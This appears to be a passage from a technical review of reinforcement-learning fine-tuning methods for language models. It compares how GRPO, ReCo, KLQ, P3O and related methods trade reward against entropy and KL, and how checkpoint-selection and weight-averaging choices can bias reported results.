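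Even without measurements of KL from the starting model, ReCo's results are hard to explain as a slower version of GRPO. ReCo's training reward rose more slowly, so the two methods had different rewards at the same step. But GRPO's entropy was 0.157 at step 100 and kept falling, while ReCo's stayed near 0.16 from step 300 to the end of training. On five mathematics benchmarks, ReCo matched GRPO's pass@k at small k, and its average pass@64 was 3.1 to 11.3 points higher, depending on the model. Park and colleagues also compared the first 300 characters of 16 responses to each prompt from the 7-billion-parameter model. By the end of training, 95 percent of these openings were distinct with ReCo, compared with 66 percent with GRPO. GRPO therefore seems to have lost more variety than its accuracy required, though we would need KL from the starting model to confirm that this was excess sharpening.

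The ReCo experiments also bear on sample reuse, because the token-level change can act only on updates after the first from each batch. On the first update, p equals p_old and the new ratio has the same gradient as the usual one. Used alone, this change raised average pass@64 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 65.8 to 67.7 percent, so how a run weights its later updates may affect how many problems the model can still solve. Park and colleagues do not report repeated training runs or the entropy of this version, and the gain could be partly chance.

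The response-level change may have accidentally strengthened the KL penalty. With G = 8 and the entropies in the table, the weight 1/(Gp̄) is typically between 0.15 and 0.23, and it shrinks the reward gradient but not the penalty gradient. AdamW largely ignores the gradient's overall size, so if the software follows the published formula, the effect would be like raising β from 0.001 to between 0.004 and 0.007. In the database-query experiment described earlier, a penalty of about this size preserved noticeably more entropy. A GRPO run with β = 0.005 would show how much of ReCo's advantage a stronger penalty can reproduce.

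### Curves of reward against KL

Studies with learned rewards are more likely to measure KL from the starting model, but they usually plot it against reward and leave out entropy. In the plot from *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* mentioned earlier, the algorithm competing with PPO is KLQ. It trains the model to predict the value of each possible next token, and it writes that value as

Q = β log(π/π₀) + V

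where V is the estimated value of the text so far. Since Q contains the policy's own probabilities, making its predictions more accurate also changes the policy.

The experiments trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarize posts and continue conversations, with four passes over each batch of 192 responses. PPO and KLQ produced almost the same curve on both tasks, but there were so few repeated runs that noise could hide a moderate difference.

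Although the curves were similar, GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength on both tasks. The uncertainty was large because each task had only 32 prompts. Still, two methods can reach the same reward at the same KL and write noticeably different text, so a plot of reward against KL can't replace a measurement of entropy.

The paper also varies the learning rate for both methods and finds persistent differences, but it plots reward minus the KL penalty against training progress. With β = 0.05, a run that gains 0.5 in reward while its KL rises by 10 nats shows no change on this plot. Plotting reward and KL separately would have shown directly whether a higher learning rate leads to more KL for the same reward.

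An older result suggests that changing the KL penalty moves a policy along one curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton scored policies with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. Runs with and without a KL penalty gave overlapping curves of gold score against KL, so stopping an unpenalized run early reached the same trade-off as training with a penalty. The researchers warned that this result was sensitive to hyperparameters and trusted it less than their other findings. If those hyperparameters included the learning rate or the number of passes, the warning would be evidence that training settings can move the curve. One of the three later recalled, without data to hand, that entropy usually fell roughly linearly during training and fluctuated more than KL.

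*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures diversity but compares methods at equal β. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made responses more diverse and lowered their reward, consistent with earlier work it cites by Kirk and colleagues (2024). Sampling at a higher temperature during training had a smaller effect on diversity. The paper's method adds a reward for novelty, and at equal β its responses were more diverse than the baseline's, with no loss of quality. But the added reward changes the optimum, so the two methods may have ended at different KLs. Measuring each run's final KL would make it possible to plot diversity and reward against KL.

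### Which selection rules favor concentrated policies

Researchers rarely report every checkpoint, and the rule they use to choose one can create a difference in entropy that the training setting did not cause. Suppose one policy answers easy problems correctly 60 percent of the time and hard problems 5 percent of the time, while a more concentrated policy answers easy problems correctly 99 percent of the time and hard ones 0.1 percent. Under both policies, the correct answer is the most likely one on easy problems but not on hard ones.

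| Measure | Varied policy: easy, hard | Concentrated policy: easy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of sampled answers | 60%, 5% | 99%, 0.1% |
| Greedy accuracy | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Pass@64 | 100%, 96% | 100%, 6% |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would favor the concentrated policy, because training rewards come from sampled answers. Greedy accuracy would be the same for both policies. Pass@64 would favor the varied policy, which still occasionally solves the hard problems. Reporting the last checkpoint also tends to favor concentration, because entropy usually keeps falling during training.

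Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding to choose an RLHF checkpoint in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on preferences simulated by a larger reward model. For their standard method, they saved a checkpoint every 160 batches and kept the one whose responses most often beat the starting model's on 1,000 test prompts, with both models decoded greedily. Sharpening every next-token distribution would not change these responses, so this rule cannot penalize a checkpoint for losing variety.

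Asghari and colleagues also report that earlier methods that keep collecting preferences during training "tank" after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delays this. Comparing last checkpoints could therefore mean comparing a policy that has already failed with one that still works but might have failed in a longer run.

Their own remedy is to add a small positive number to the reinforcement signal of every response. The signals for the two responses in a pair would otherwise cancel, so training now reinforces sampled responses slightly more on average. This resembles the low baselines that made policies concentrate sooner in the experiments by Chung and colleagues. The remedy might therefore both raise the greedy win rate and make responses less varied, but Asghari and colleagues do not report entropy.

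Picking the checkpoint with the best score also inflates that score by chance. The best of twenty equally good checkpoints will score about 1.9 standard deviations above their average. On a benchmark of 30 problems, with one sampled answer per problem and a 50 percent chance of success on each, that gap is about 17 percentage points. Asghari and colleagues guard against this by measuring final performance on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. This corrects the score, but the chosen checkpoint may still come from almost anywhere on a plateau. In the GRPO run by Park and colleagues, entropy halved between steps 300 and 580. If accuracy had been flat over that period, the chance selection of one checkpoint over another could have changed the reported entropy by a factor of two.

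In the earlier AppWorld experiments, GRPO had also lost much more entropy by the last checkpoint than by the best one. A fair report gives reward, entropy and KL for the same checkpoint.

### Runs that peak and then fail

When a run peaks and then declines, the rule for choosing a checkpoint can determine which method appears better. Fakoor and colleagues compared GRPO with P3O, which replaces the fixed clip range with a limit that adapts to each batch. P3O computes the effective sample size of the importance ratios, defined as the square of their mean divided by the mean of their squares. This value is 1 when all the ratios are the same, but falls to 0.60 if 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 10. P3O then caps every token's weight at that value and pulls the policy more strongly toward the one that generated the samples.

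In one experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards, with responses generated in a less precise 8-bit format. GRPO led P3O for the first 15 steps. Both peaked at step 16, with training rewards of 0.542 for GRPO and 0.550 for P3O. GRPO then fell below its starting reward by step 22 and below 0.1 by step 27, while P3O stayed above 0.49 until step 35. The two methods are therefore nearly tied when compared at their best checkpoints, but P3O is far ahead when they are compared at step 30.

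The GRPO policy at step 30 looks more broken than over-concentrated, although Fakoor and colleagues do not report entropy. Its average pass@k was at most 6 percent for every k tested, always below the untrained model's. A policy that had merely settled on one good answer per problem would still have a high pass@1.

The learning rate may have contributed to the collapse. It was warming up over the first 50 steps, so at the peak it had reached only about a third of its full value and was still rising. A lower maximum rate might have delayed or prevented the collapse. Each setting had only one run, and results varied between settings. In another experiment, which sampled responses at a temperature of 0.6, both methods collapsed after step 13, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with 8-bit responses did not collapse under either method.

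When a run's reward peaks and then collapses, the part before the peak is the most useful for a test at equal KL. After the collapse, KL may keep growing while reward falls, and the policy is then so far from any optimum that its entropy is poor evidence of ordinary sharpening. If a high learning rate causes the collapse, that is a serious problem, but a different one from leaving a working policy too concentrated.

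### Averaging scores and averaging weights

Averaging scores over late checkpoints, as Hao and colleagues did, still favors late policies. It also averages the entropies of several policies without producing a more varied policy. Averaging the checkpoints' weights does produce a new policy, which could be less concentrated.

The two-response example, where any departure from 50/50 is excess, suggests that averaging checkpoints would help when there is a KL penalty. The policy then fluctuates around 50/50, so averaging the logits of five checkpoints far enough apart to be nearly independent would cut the average excess KL to about a fifth.

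Without a penalty, noise accumulates, and late checkpoints share most of their accidental drift. As long as the policy stays near 50/50, averaging the logits over the last tenth of the run still leaves about 93 percent of the excess, and averaging over the whole run leaves a third. The usual practice of averaging only the last few checkpoints would therefore do little for the runs that need it most. These figures are at best a guide for neural networks, where averaging weights is only roughly like averaging logits.

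Asghari and colleagues maintain a moving average of the weights, but they use it as an anchor for the KL penalty and do not test it as a final policy. Because this anchor follows the policy, the penalty limits how quickly the policy moves away from its recent past but not how far it can eventually drift from the starting model. Two runs with the same penalty coefficient may therefore end at very different KLs from the starting model.

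Averaged weights also lag behind the latest ones. An average that keeps 99 percent of its old value at each update reflects weights about 100 updates old. The averaged policy may have higher entropy only because it resembles an earlier policy, so averaged policies need to be compared at equal KL too.

### Entropy over the whole run

If entropy matters because it lets a policy discover better responses during training, measuring it at a single checkpoint may be the wrong approach. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko et al.) reports that a policy's cumulative entropy up to a checkpoint correlated with its test accuracy and predicted performance better than final entropy did. Runs whose entropies differed only in the last few steps performed about equally well. The correlation was stronger on AppWorld than on AIME.

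Part of this correlation may come from the length of training. If cumulative entropy is a sum over steps, it can only grow, and accuracy usually rises with training too, so later checkpoints of the same run would tend to have more of both even if entropy had no effect on learning. Comparing different runs after the same number of steps removes this problem, and Petrenko and colleagues found that on AppWorld, algorithms that lost entropy early ended with lower accuracy. But those algorithms also differed in other ways, such as their clipping and their use of old samples.

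In another of their experiments, more concentrated policies were harder to train on a new task, even though they had been selected for accuracy. They took the most accurate checkpoint from training Qwen3-8B on AIME-style problems and continued training it on AppWorld, then repeated the experiment in the opposite order, with three seeds each. Policies first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly. Policies first trained with DAPO, and especially with a version of GRPO with entropy control, kept more entropy and learned it better. Starting the second stage from checkpoints at equal KL from the original model would show whether the lost entropy caused this difference or whether the GRPO policies had moved further from that model.
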